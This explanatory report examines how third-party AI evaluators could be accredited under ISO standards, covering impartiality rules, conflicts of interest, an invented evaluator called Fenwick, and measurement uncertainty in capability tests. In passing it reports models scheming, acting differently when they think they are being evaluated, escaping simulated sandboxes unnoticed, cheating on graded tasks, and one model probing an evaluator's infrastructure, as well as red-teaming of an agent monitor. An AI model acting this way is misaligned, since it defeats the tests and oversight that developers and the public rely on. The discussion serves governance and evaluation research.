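# Accreditation and ongoing quality inspection of third-party AI evaluators

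## What accreditation is and who checks whom

Accreditation is formal confirmation by an authorised body that an organisation which tests, inspects or certifies things is competent and impartial for a defined set of tasks. Laboratories that measure lead in drinking water commonly hold it, as do many firms that certify fire doors. Third-party AI evaluators do comparable work. They are separate from both the developer and the user of an AI model, and they test the most capable ("frontier") models or audit the companies that build them. Johnson reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. But hardly anyone checks the evaluators in the way that accreditation bodies check a water laboratory. A single check at the start might not be enough, because an evaluator can become much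 less independent in the years after its approval.

Accreditation covers work called conformity assessment. The UK government's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* defines this as demonstrating that what someone supplies meets the requirements specified or claimed for it. Assessors can assess a product, process, management system, organisation or person, through testing, inspection, audit or certification. Any body that does this work is an assessor, from a small laboratory to a multinational certifier.

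### From a claim about a model to the top of the chain

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. At first, the claim rests on tests that the developer designed, paid for and ran itself. An outside evaluator can check the claim by running its own tests on the model or by reviewing whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. In most industries, the company selling the product pays for this check. In AI, some evaluators refuse developers' money and others work on commercial terms.

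An accreditation body would examine the evaluator, not the AI model. Its staff would read the evaluator's procedures and records, question the people who do the testing, watch some of them at work, and check how the evaluator handles conflicts of interest. The UK government's *Conformity assessment and accreditation* uses a common phrase for this, "checking the checkers". Accreditation covers only what the body has examined. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) explain that it applies to a "specific service" within a written scope, so a laboratory accredited for kettles is not accredited for toys. The accreditation body then makes surveillance visits at intervals.

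Assessors pay fees to the body that accredits them, so the accreditation body has the same conflict of interest as an assessor paid by the client it assesses. Countries handle this differently. Britain has a single national accreditation body, the not-for-profit UKAS, so a laboratory unhappy with a strict assessment cannot switch to a domestic competitor. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB).

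Accreditation bodies in turn undergo peer evaluation, in which teams from other accreditation bodies assess them against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011. The members largely support this system themselves, through subscriptions and by lending staff. A body that passes can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, whose signatories treat one another's accredited reports and certificates as technically equivalent. No higher body oversees the accreditation bodies. Because they depend on each other's reputations, they have a reason to be strict with a weak member but also, arguably, to keep its failings quiet.

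Nobody in this chain routinely repeats the original test, so the evaluator could be wrong about the biological weapon even if the accreditation body found every procedure in order.

Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran the top level of accreditation: the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), mainly for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), for certifiers. On 1 January 2026 they merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand. One recognition arrangement replaces the previous two, six regional bodies still support the peer evaluations, and the old marks stay valid during the changeover, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). ILAC's *A short History of the Global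 Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* counts 159 members signed up before it opened. It promotes the acceptance of results from more than 70,000 laboratories, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

The mutual recognition arrangement has no legal force of its own. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, points out that recognition follows only where a state's law, or a contract between parties to a voluntary scheme, refers to the arrangement. Legislators who want AI evaluators inside this system would have to refer to the arrangement in the statute.

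### Accreditation, certification and designation

People use "certification" and "accreditation" loosely. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell an office kettle in the United States. A laboratory boils it dry, measures how much current leaks through the casing, and writes a test report. A certifier reviews the report, perhaps visits the factory, and issues a certification, which is a written statement that this model meets the safety standard. BSI, itself a certifier, gives much the same definition in *What are the differences between accreditation and certification*, and adds that certification counts as accredited only if an accreditation body has formally recognised the certifier.

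The accreditation body assesses the laboratory and the certifier but does not test the kettle itself. Designation is a separate decision by a public authority. For equipment in American workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration decides whose certificates satisfy its rules and calls this decision recognition. An assessor can be accredited without being designated, in which case its certificates may impress customers but carry no legal weight. An authority can also designate an assessor after its own examination, without involving an accreditation body.

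UKAS (2022) warns that certification to ISO 9001, a standard for quality management systems, does not prove that a laboratory's measurements are good, though customers may take it that way. The standard covers how an organisation manages itself, not its technical competence to produce valid results. UKAS sells accreditation and so has an interest in making this distinction, but the point is sound. An AI evaluator with excellent paperwork could qualify for the certificate even if its test of hacking ability were badly designed.

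Each kind of assessor has its own standard, and accreditation bodies sign the global arrangement activity by activity, as Lithuania's entry in Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* illustrates. These are the ones that matter for AI evaluation:

- ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories that test or calibrate.
- ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine an item or a process and often rely on professional judgement to decide whether it meets requirements.
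- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation bodies themselves.

### What AI evaluators do

Developers hire outsiders for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, distinguishes assessments that confirm the developer's own work, by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning, from those that address the same question with other methods. It also counts supplying expertise the developer lacks, such as a biologist's, as third-party assessment. An outsider in that last role is closer to a contractor than to a check on the developer, so the label "third-party" alone is weak evidence of independence.

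Capability tests measure what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* after about a year of work. In automated tests, the model answers questions and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme from human experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a longer task, such as finding a hidden "flag" on a target computer. Human uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring what a person could do with the model, which is the actual worry. The institute expected a light automated round to take a few days and the most intensive round to take several weeks.

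Tests of behaviour concern what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Apollo Research, for example, specialises in detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such tests can mislead if a model behaves differently depending on whom it believes it is talking to. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, varied this belief while keeping the tasks the same. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the model's answers tended to be more cautious when it believed the user worked at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but a model might also behave better than usual when it believes it is talking to an evaluator.

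In tests of safeguards, the evaluator tries to break the protections around a model. The evaluator may coax the model into answering a request it should refuse, or attack the developer's internal defences. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* described how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

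Audits of safety practice examine the company rather than the model. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part in the assessment.

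AI evaluators do different kinds of work, which complicates accreditation. A capability test resembles laboratory work under ISO/IEC 17025, while a review of a company's risk report is closer to inspection or audit. An organisation like METR does both and would probably need more than one accreditation.

### Who the evaluators are, and how they get access and money

The better-known specialist evaluators include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks. Larger commercial firms have also entered the field. Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models through Faculty, its specialist AI business, and Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. The main government evaluators are AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

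Most third-party evaluators see only what the developer chooses to show them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often have only black-box access, meaning they can question the model and read its output but cannot look at its internal workings. They also tend to get days of access when they would want weeks. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

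In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a much deeper form of access for a METR team, which it called "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

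Two METR publications show that when an evaluator gets deeper access, the public may be able to verify less of what it finds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access assessment. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take more of the later assessment on trust, so it matters more whether METR deserves that trust.

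Deep access can also bring auditors socially close to the people they audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies, nor any donation made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees, but it does use large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office, and AISI, a government body, is among its funders. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture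 each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

### The missing level

As of early December 2026, no organisation is known to have accreditation for testing frontier AI models. Accreditation bodies in China, South Korea or Singapore may have granted one without attracting notice abroad, but nothing suggests that the evaluators American developers now hire have one. The known AI accreditations cover related work. ANAB accredited an inspection laboratory run by the chipmaker NVIDIA under ISO/IEC 17020, but ANAB (2026) describes the laboratory's subject as the safety of "physical AI", such as robots and autonomous machines. In Britain, UKAS has accredited BSI to certify AI management systems, which concern how a company governs its AI rather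 than how a given model performs.

For now, developers choose their own evaluators and largely set the requirements for them. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it. Evaluators have drafted conditions too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out ownership by a frontier developer, other significant business with one, and payment that depends on the findings. Whether Accenture meets the condition on other business depends on its other dealings with Anthropic, which no accreditation body is examining. In the White House Accord of September 2026, leading developers promised to use outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord doesn't specify what qualifications they need. Desai (2026) complains about this in *Schellman CEO*, though Desai runs a firm that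 sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes formally accrediting AI auditors and having a neutral body assign them to companies.

There is a decent argument that it is too early to accredit and inspect AI evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. In its first year, AISI similarly judged the science too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. If they are right, an accreditation body assessing technical competence would have no agreed method to judge it against in some areas.

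An outsider could start checking an evaluator's impartiality today, without waiting for the science of AI evaluation to mature, by establishing who owns the evaluator, who pays it and who may edit its reports. The answers can change quickly. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, said that Christiano joined after it had ended. If so, a check of board ties at the start of the investigation would not have found this one.

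## Impartiality rules for laboratories, inspection bodies and certifiers

An evaluator is independent if it has no ownership, financial or personal ties to the company it assesses. It is impartial if its judgement is objective, and it can be impartial despite such ties if they do not affect its results. A car maker's own laboratory is not independent, for example, but it may measure exhaust fumes honestly, and accreditation bodies do accredit such laboratories. The standards for laboratories, inspection bodies and certifiers all require impartiality, but they differ considerably in how much independence they require.

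### Clause 4.1 of the laboratory standard

Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025:2017 requires a laboratory to work impartially and organise itself to protect its impartiality (4.1.1). Its management must commit to impartiality (4.1.2), and the laboratory must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise it (4.1.3). The laboratory must also identify risks to its impartiality on an ongoing basis, including risks from its own relationships and those of its staff (4.1.4). A note lists possible sources of risk, including ownership, governance, shared resources, finances, contracts and commissions for bringing in customers. The laboratory must be able to show how it eliminates or minimises any risk it finds (4.1.5).

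The words "on an ongoing basis" mean that a laboratory must keep analysing risks to its impartiality after it is accredited. If it writes a flawless risk analysis for its first accreditation visit and never reviews it again, the assessors can record a nonconformity at their next visit, even if nobody has behaved badly. METR is not accredited, but if it were, it would have had to add Paul Christiano's seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation to its analysis before taking on more work at OpenAI.

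Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025 contains no list of forbidden ties, and 4.1.4 states that a relationship does not necessarily create a risk. The clause also sets no limit on how much of a laboratory's income may come from one customer, so a laboratory with a single customer can be accredited if it can show how it handles the risk to its impartiality. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, by contrast, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed audit client for five years running normally has to give that client up.

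### Type A and Type non-A inspection bodies

A new edition of the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, came out in March 2026. Accredited inspection bodies worldwide have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The Irish accreditation body, INAB, will withdraw any accreditation still based on the 2012 edition on 30 March 2029, according to its *Transition Requirements for Inspection Bodies to ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026).

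NATA, Australia's accreditation body, compares the two editions of the inspection standard clause by clause in its *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026). An inspection body's core duty is almost the same as a laboratory's. It must keep monitoring its activities and relationships for threats to impartiality, and eliminate or minimise any it finds. It also must not pay inspection staff in a way that influences the results, a rule that is not in clause 4.1 of the laboratory standard.

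The larger difference from the laboratory standard is in Annex A, which sets independence requirements. The 2012 edition had three classes of inspection body. Type A bodies were independent of everyone with a stake in the item inspected. Type B bodies were separate in-house units that inspected only for their parent organisation, and Type C bodies had similar ties but could also inspect for outsiders. The 2026 edition keeps Type A and replaces the other two with a single class, Type non-A.

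A Type A body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect or similar competing items. The body may not belong to a legal entity that does any of this. It also may not share owners, board appointees or senior management with such an entity, unless they have no influence on the outcome of an inspection. Nor may the entity be able to influence the outcome by any other means, including a contract that gives it authority over the inspection body. Google could not run a Type A body that inspects Anthropic's models, because it makes competing ones. According to NATA, a Type A body must now also be independent of purchasers and regulators, so METR might have to explain its contract with the EU's AI Office.

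The word "use" in that list is awkward for AI evaluators, who routinely work with frontier models. When METR staff assessed research at Anthropic, they used free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A literal reading of Type A would exclude nearly everyone able to do the work. EU product law explicitly allows assessors to use products they need for their own operations. Accreditation bodies would probably have to make a similar exception for AI models, though none is known to have faced the question.

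The rules for Type non-A are much looser. The organisation must separate inspection from its other activities, and the same person may not both design and inspect an item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it and the results do not suffer. So a frontier developer's internal safety team could in principle get accredited as a Type non-A body and inspect its employer's models. Readers therefore learn little about an inspection body's independence from its accreditation unless they also know its type. An organisation can also be Type A for some activities and non-A for others.

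UKAS describes the new edition's requirements on impartiality and independence as "strengthened". I̶NATA's comparison makes this look generous.

It marks every change to the impartiality clause as editorial and traces the non-A rules back to the old Type C, the loosest of the three classes.

### Certifiers, consultancy and the outside committee

The certifier standard, ISO/IEC 17065:2012, also requires certifiers to keep identifying risks to their impartiality (4.2.3 and 4.2.4). It is stricter than the other two standards about consultancy, because a certifier that had advised a manufacturer on a product's design would be judging its own advice. Neither the certifier nor any other part of the same legal entity may make the products it certifies or offer consultancy to its clients (4.2.6). The certifier may explain why a product failed, as long as it does not design the repair.

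This could affect a fair number of AI evaluators. A firm that helped to design a model's refusal training in the spring could not certify the model in the autumn, even if it used different staff. But a legally separate sister company could provide that help, as long as the certifier's managers and decision-makers took no part in the sister company's work (4.2.8).

The standard also has rules for individuals. Staff must declare past and present associations with the suppliers of products they will assess (6.1.3). Someone who has consulted on a product may not review it or decide on its certification for a set period, often two years (4.2.10). The people who make the final decision must not have carried out the evaluation (7.6.2).

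Clause 5.2 requires a "mechanism for safeguarding impartiality", usually a committee. Neither of the other standards requires anything similar. The committee must represent the parties with a significant interest in the certification in a balanced way, so that no single interest dominates. The certifier's own staff count as one interest. Members must get the information they need, and if management ignores their advice, they may act on their own, for example by informing the accreditation body. For an AI certifier, the committee might include a hospital that uses the model, a biosecurity specialist and a consumer group.

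The laboratory and certifier standards may eventually change too. NATA says the new inspection standard follows a common structure set by CASCO, ISO's conformity assessment committee, which also maintains the other two. It is unclear whether a formal revision of either has begun. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) still cited the 2017 edition of the laboratory standard in autumn 2026. Legislators who cite an edition by year will probably have to update the reference.

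### A worked example: Fenwick and Calder

Fenwick is an invented evaluator that tests AI models and reviews risk reports. It earns $10 million a year, $6 million of it from one developer, Calder. Calder also gives it computing credits worth $2 million. Nine of Fenwick's 25 staff used to work at Calder. Calder may read Fenwick's reports before publication. Fenwick's contract with Calder ends in December, and Fenwick would like another. When Fenwick was first accredited, Calder supplied only 15% of its income.

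Fenwick costs $9 million a year to run. Without Calder, its income would be $4 million, leaving a $5 million gap. Fenwick can reduce the risk by finding other clients, holding enough in reserve to cover a year's shortfall, and keeping the people who decide on findings away from sales and renewal bonuses. An assessor can inspect the accounts, the pay scheme and any board minutes that discuss the dependence. The assessor should also count Calder's credits, which raise its share of income from 60% to 67% ($8 million out of $12 million). Comparing the accounts with those from the first accreditation would show how far the share has risen.

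But everyone at Fenwick still knows who pays most of their salaries. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. The surest remedy is for someone other than the company being evaluated to choose and pay the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund administrator that would pay evaluators for completed milestones, whatever they conclude.

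The free credits are a gift, and Calder can also stop supplying them at a bad moment. Fenwick could agree a fixed amount in the contract for the whole assessment, use those credits only for that work, and buy its own for everything else. The contract, usage logs and accounts would show whether it did. Fenwick would still depend on Calder for access, because nobody can test a closed model without the developer's cooperation.

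Former Calder employees recruited by Fenwick may hold Calder shares, have friends there, or end up assessing systems they built. Some may hope to go back. Fenwick could keep them off their old projects, impose a cooling-off period, exclude anyone who still holds shares, and require staff to report job talks with Calder as soon as the talks begin. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses staff rotation, cooling-off periods and yearly written statements of independence. An accreditation assessor can check such statements against CVs, share declarations and the list of who worked on which assessment.

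Fenwick can hardly stop hiring from developers, though. The inspection standard requires inspectors to understand the technology behind what they inspect, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with frontier companies' staff. People hired from developers would still have old friendships and habits of thought from their time there.

**Review before publication.** Calder might press Fenwick to soften its conclusions or remove the evidence for them. Under these standards, an inspection body must tell its client beforehand what it intends to publish, and must keep most other information from the job confidential unless the client agrees otherwise. So Fenwick needs a contract that gives it the right to publish and limits Calder to correcting facts and removing defined kinds of sensitive information. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants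 a time limit on redactions.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether any redaction matters to its conclusions. Fenwick should keep every draft, with Calder's comments and the reasons for each change. An assessor could then compare the version Calder received with the published one. A legitimate redaction can still remove the most important evidence. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR dealt with this problem as well as it could by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

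**Repeat business.** Fenwick may go easy on Calder because it wants another contract. Field evidence on certifiers in other industries gives good reason to take this risk seriously. A long fixed contract that Calder cannot end early over unwelcome findings would help, as would having someone other than Calder choose the next evaluator, though no procedure can remove Fenwick's hope of more work. An assessor can read the contract and check whether Fenwick's findings became milder as renewal dates approached, but with perhaps twenty reports to compare, the assessor would notice only an obvious pattern.

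The standards would treat these arrangements as follows, on a plain reading of their clauses:

| Arrangement | Laboratory (17025) | Inspection, Type A | Inspection, Type non-A | Certifier (17065) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of income from Calder | Manage | Manage; forbidden if it lets Calder influence outcomes | Manage | Manage, and inform the impartiality mechanism |
| Free credits | Manage | Manage, if the ban on "use" has an exception for them | Manage | Manage, and inform the impartiality mechanism |
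| Former Calder staff | Manage | Manage; forbidden if they still help to build Calder's models | Manage; nobody may inspect an item they designed | Manage; recent consultants may not review or decide |
| Calder reads reports first | Manage; a veto over findings is forbidden | Manage; a veto is forbidden | Manage; a veto is forbidden | Manage; a veto is forbidden |
| Hope of another contract | Manage | Manage | Manage | Manage, and inform the impartiality mechanism |

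With good documentation, Fenwick could probably get accredited as a laboratory while keeping all five arrangements. Its financial tie to Calder might cost it only Type A status, and only if an accreditation body decided that providing 60% of Fenwick's income gives Calder influence over outcomes. That would be a bold decision, since most inspection bodies depend on their clients' fees.

### The evaluators' own standard

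AI evaluators have also written rules for themselves. Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues (2025) drew up *AEF-1*, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent AI evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, which describes it as a standard and checklist. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, was an early adopter, along with METR and SecureBio.

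The ISO standards apply to an organisation, while an evaluator fills in the AEF-1 checklist for a particular evaluation. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including a competitor's equity stake in it, and state whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. People who hold equity in the developer must take no part in the evaluation.

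AEF-1 is stricter about share ownership than the three ISO standards, which would treat an individual assessor's stock in a client as a risk to manage but do not expressly bar it. AEF-1 is also better for the public because it requires disclosure, whereas under 17025 Fenwick could keep its whole risk analysis in a file that only the accreditation body's assessors ever read. However, no accreditation body checks whether the answers on an AEF-1 checklist are true.

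*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in AEF-1. The employment question covers only people who work for both sides simultaneously, so it misses someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually look further back, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the October assessment, yet the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR did not hide the talks (Bak-Coleman cites its own disclosures), but the checklist did not cover them. The certifier standard's duty to declare past associations would cover someone who left the developer last month, and its duty to reveal any conflict of interest should cover the job talks.

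Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire, an AI company in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. A Type A inspection body would also have to show that Anthropic cannot influence the outcome. The public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

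### What the paperwork can and cannot prove

A sceptic could still object that these clauses reward good documentation. Fenwick can write an excellent analysis of its dependence on Calder, get accredited, and remain just as dependent. The clauses also do little to limit two of the more worrying influences, a shared outlook and the fear of losing access.

The worry about outlook is plausible. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, about an ideological "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers move in the same circles and think alike about AI's risks. An earlier post, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces how members of the AI Evaluator Forum share board members and funders, and how staff move between companies and evaluators. If both sides believe that biological weapons are the main danger,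 they may both neglect less dramatic harms. Because this involves no bribe or broken rule, there is nothing to enter in the risk analysis.

Fear of losing access is almost as hard to detect. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with it, and the ISO standards do little better. But this fear does not always stop an evaluator from disagreeing publicly with a developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though it had unusually deep access to lose. This is one case, and METR takes no money from Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of how Fenwick would behave.

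Documents make later breaches provable, which is the best reply to the sceptic. Suppose Fenwick's lead evaluator signs a statement in March that no job talks with Calder are under way, delivers a mild report on the company in April and joins it in June. The move alone would look bad but prove nothing. If an inspector then finds a record of a job interview in February, the signed statement can be shown to be false. Under the new inspection standard, when an inspection did not follow the body's own procedures, the body must also analyse the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, notify the client and recall the work. The discovery could therefore affect reports already published.

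This reply seems right for anything that leaves a trace outside the evaluator's own files: invoices, shareholdings, job applications, and drafts that the developer also holds. But it works only if someone with the power to demand those records does so. It works less well when the problem is the evaluator's fear of losing access. Comparing drafts can reveal a finding that disappeared after Calder's review, but not one that Fenwick's staff left out of the first draft because they knew how Calder would react.

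The reply mostly fails for shared outlook, and better records would not fix that. It would help more to have several evaluators with different backgrounds assess the same developer, especially if they publish where they disagree, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. The impartiality committee in the certifier standard could also include people who see the risks differently, although the certifier decides whom to invite.

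## Applying the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 to a test of AI capability

An evaluator can have no ties to any developer and still be bad at testing. Checking it against the impartiality clause of ISO/IEC 17025 would not reveal this, but most of the standard covers other requirements. According to UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), the standard sets out what laboratories must do to show that they run a quality system, are technically competent and can generate technically valid results.

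Calder, a client of the invented evaluator Fenwick, wants to announce that its new model is below a danger threshold. The threshold is solving 50% of the tasks in some hazardous field, such as working out why a virology experiment failed. Fenwick gives the model 100 tasks and it solves 40. An assessor working through the standard's technical clauses would probably not accept the announcement, even though the score is 10 percentage points below the threshold.

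### What the 40% measures

In metrology, the measurand is the quantity a test is supposed to measure. For lead in drinking water, it is the mass of lead per litre, which is not in dispute. For Calder's model, it could reasonably be either the average success rate with ordinary prompts and tools or the highest rate that a skilled and patient attacker could achieve with the model. A danger threshold presumably concerns the attacker's rate, but test results tend to fall below it. After its first year of testing, UK AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to measuring that rate.

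Smaller choices of definition matter too. In tests that AISI published in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its total. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs there. A threshold of 30% would therefore give opposite verdicts depending on whether its drafters meant to count refusals.

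### Choosing and validating the method

Clause 7.2 lets a laboratory use a recognised standard method once it has verified that it can perform the method properly. No international standard method exists for testing hazardous capabilities, so Fenwick has to use its own and validate it. Validation means showing by evidence that the method is fit for its intended use. The standard suggests ways to do this, such as measuring the method's bias against a reference, varying the conditions to see how robust the results are, and comparing the results with those of other methods or laboratories.

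Fenwick could show a fair amount of this today. Take the grading. UK AISI calibrates its grading models against scores from human experts. Suppose Fenwick's own comparison shows that its grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A raw score of 40% would then correspond to a true rate of about 41%, because (0.40 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.41. Fenwick can make that correction and state how uncertain it is. (The calculations below assume that the 40% is already corrected.)

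An evaluator can also show that it did not tune its prompts on the tasks it later used for scoring. Tuning and scoring on the same tasks overstates what a model can do, so UK AISI keeps a separate set of tasks for each.

Cheating is harder to rule out. A model may find the answer file or exploit a flaw in the scoring, and so appear to have solved a task it could not do. AISI built a monitor to find such cases and estimated how many it missed by testing it on examples that people had identified by hand. This is, in effect, method validation. Even so, AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. In one cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

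The largest gap is between the test tasks and the real harm. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a novice to cause an epidemic, so evaluators use harmless proxies, and somebody has to show that success on the proxy predicts success at the harmful task. UK AISI intends its automated tests to correlate with the results of expert probing and of studies of human uplift, and warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. A published comparison of these results across, say, ten models would be good validation evidence, although uplift studies also rely on proxy tasks.

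### Traceability

A laboratory's scales are linked to the kilogram through an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty. The term for this in clause 6.5 is metrological traceability. Where a link to the international system of units is impossible, laboratories may use other references under the standard. One is a certified reference material, such as a bottle of water with a certified lead content. Another is a clearly described method, supported by suitable comparisons, that users accept as fit for purpose.

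Fenwick can count solved tasks without a physical reference standard, such as a calibrated kilogram weight. It can record the exact versions of the model, tasks, grader and software, so that another laboratory could in principle repeat the test. The reference is simple for hidden-flag tasks, because the model either produced the flag or did not. For open-ended biology questions, the reference is a panel of experts, and a different panel might mark the same answers differently.

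AI evaluation has no equivalent of the certified bottle of water. One candidate is a set of tasks of certified difficulty, but several laboratories would have to use it while keeping it out of every developer's training data. A frozen model with a certified success rate seems more practical. Anyone can keep an unchanged copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the trained parameters. If Fenwick ran it every month and its score moved from 31% to 38%, something in Fenwick's set-up must have changed. But a model frozen in 2026 might be too weak by 2028 to show whether the hardest tasks still work.

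Human performance is another possible reference, and UK AISI compares models with experts or novices. The human score depends on how much time people get, whether they may use the internet and whether anyone pays them to try hard, so without an agreed protocol, "as good as an expert" can mean different things at two laboratories.

### Adding up the uncertainty

Clause 7.6 requires a laboratory to identify the contributions to its measurement uncertainty and to account for all the significant ones. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* defines uncertainty as covering all variation in a result, including variation due to sampling.

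Sampling is the part that evaluators most often report. Fenwick's 100 tasks stand for a much larger number it could have written, and another 100 would have given a somewhat different score. If the tasks are independent, the standard uncertainty is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or 4.9 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than some limit, Fenwick adds 1.645 times the standard uncertainty to its result:

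40 + 1.645 × 4.9 ≈ 48%

On this reckoning the model is below the threshold. But Fenwick's comparison with human experts leaves 2 points of uncertainty from grading errors. Fenwick also repeated the test with several sensible combinations of prompts and tools, and the scores varied with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the three sources are independent of one another, they combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

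√(4.9² + 2² + 6²) ≈ 8 points

40 + 1.645 × 8 ≈ 53%

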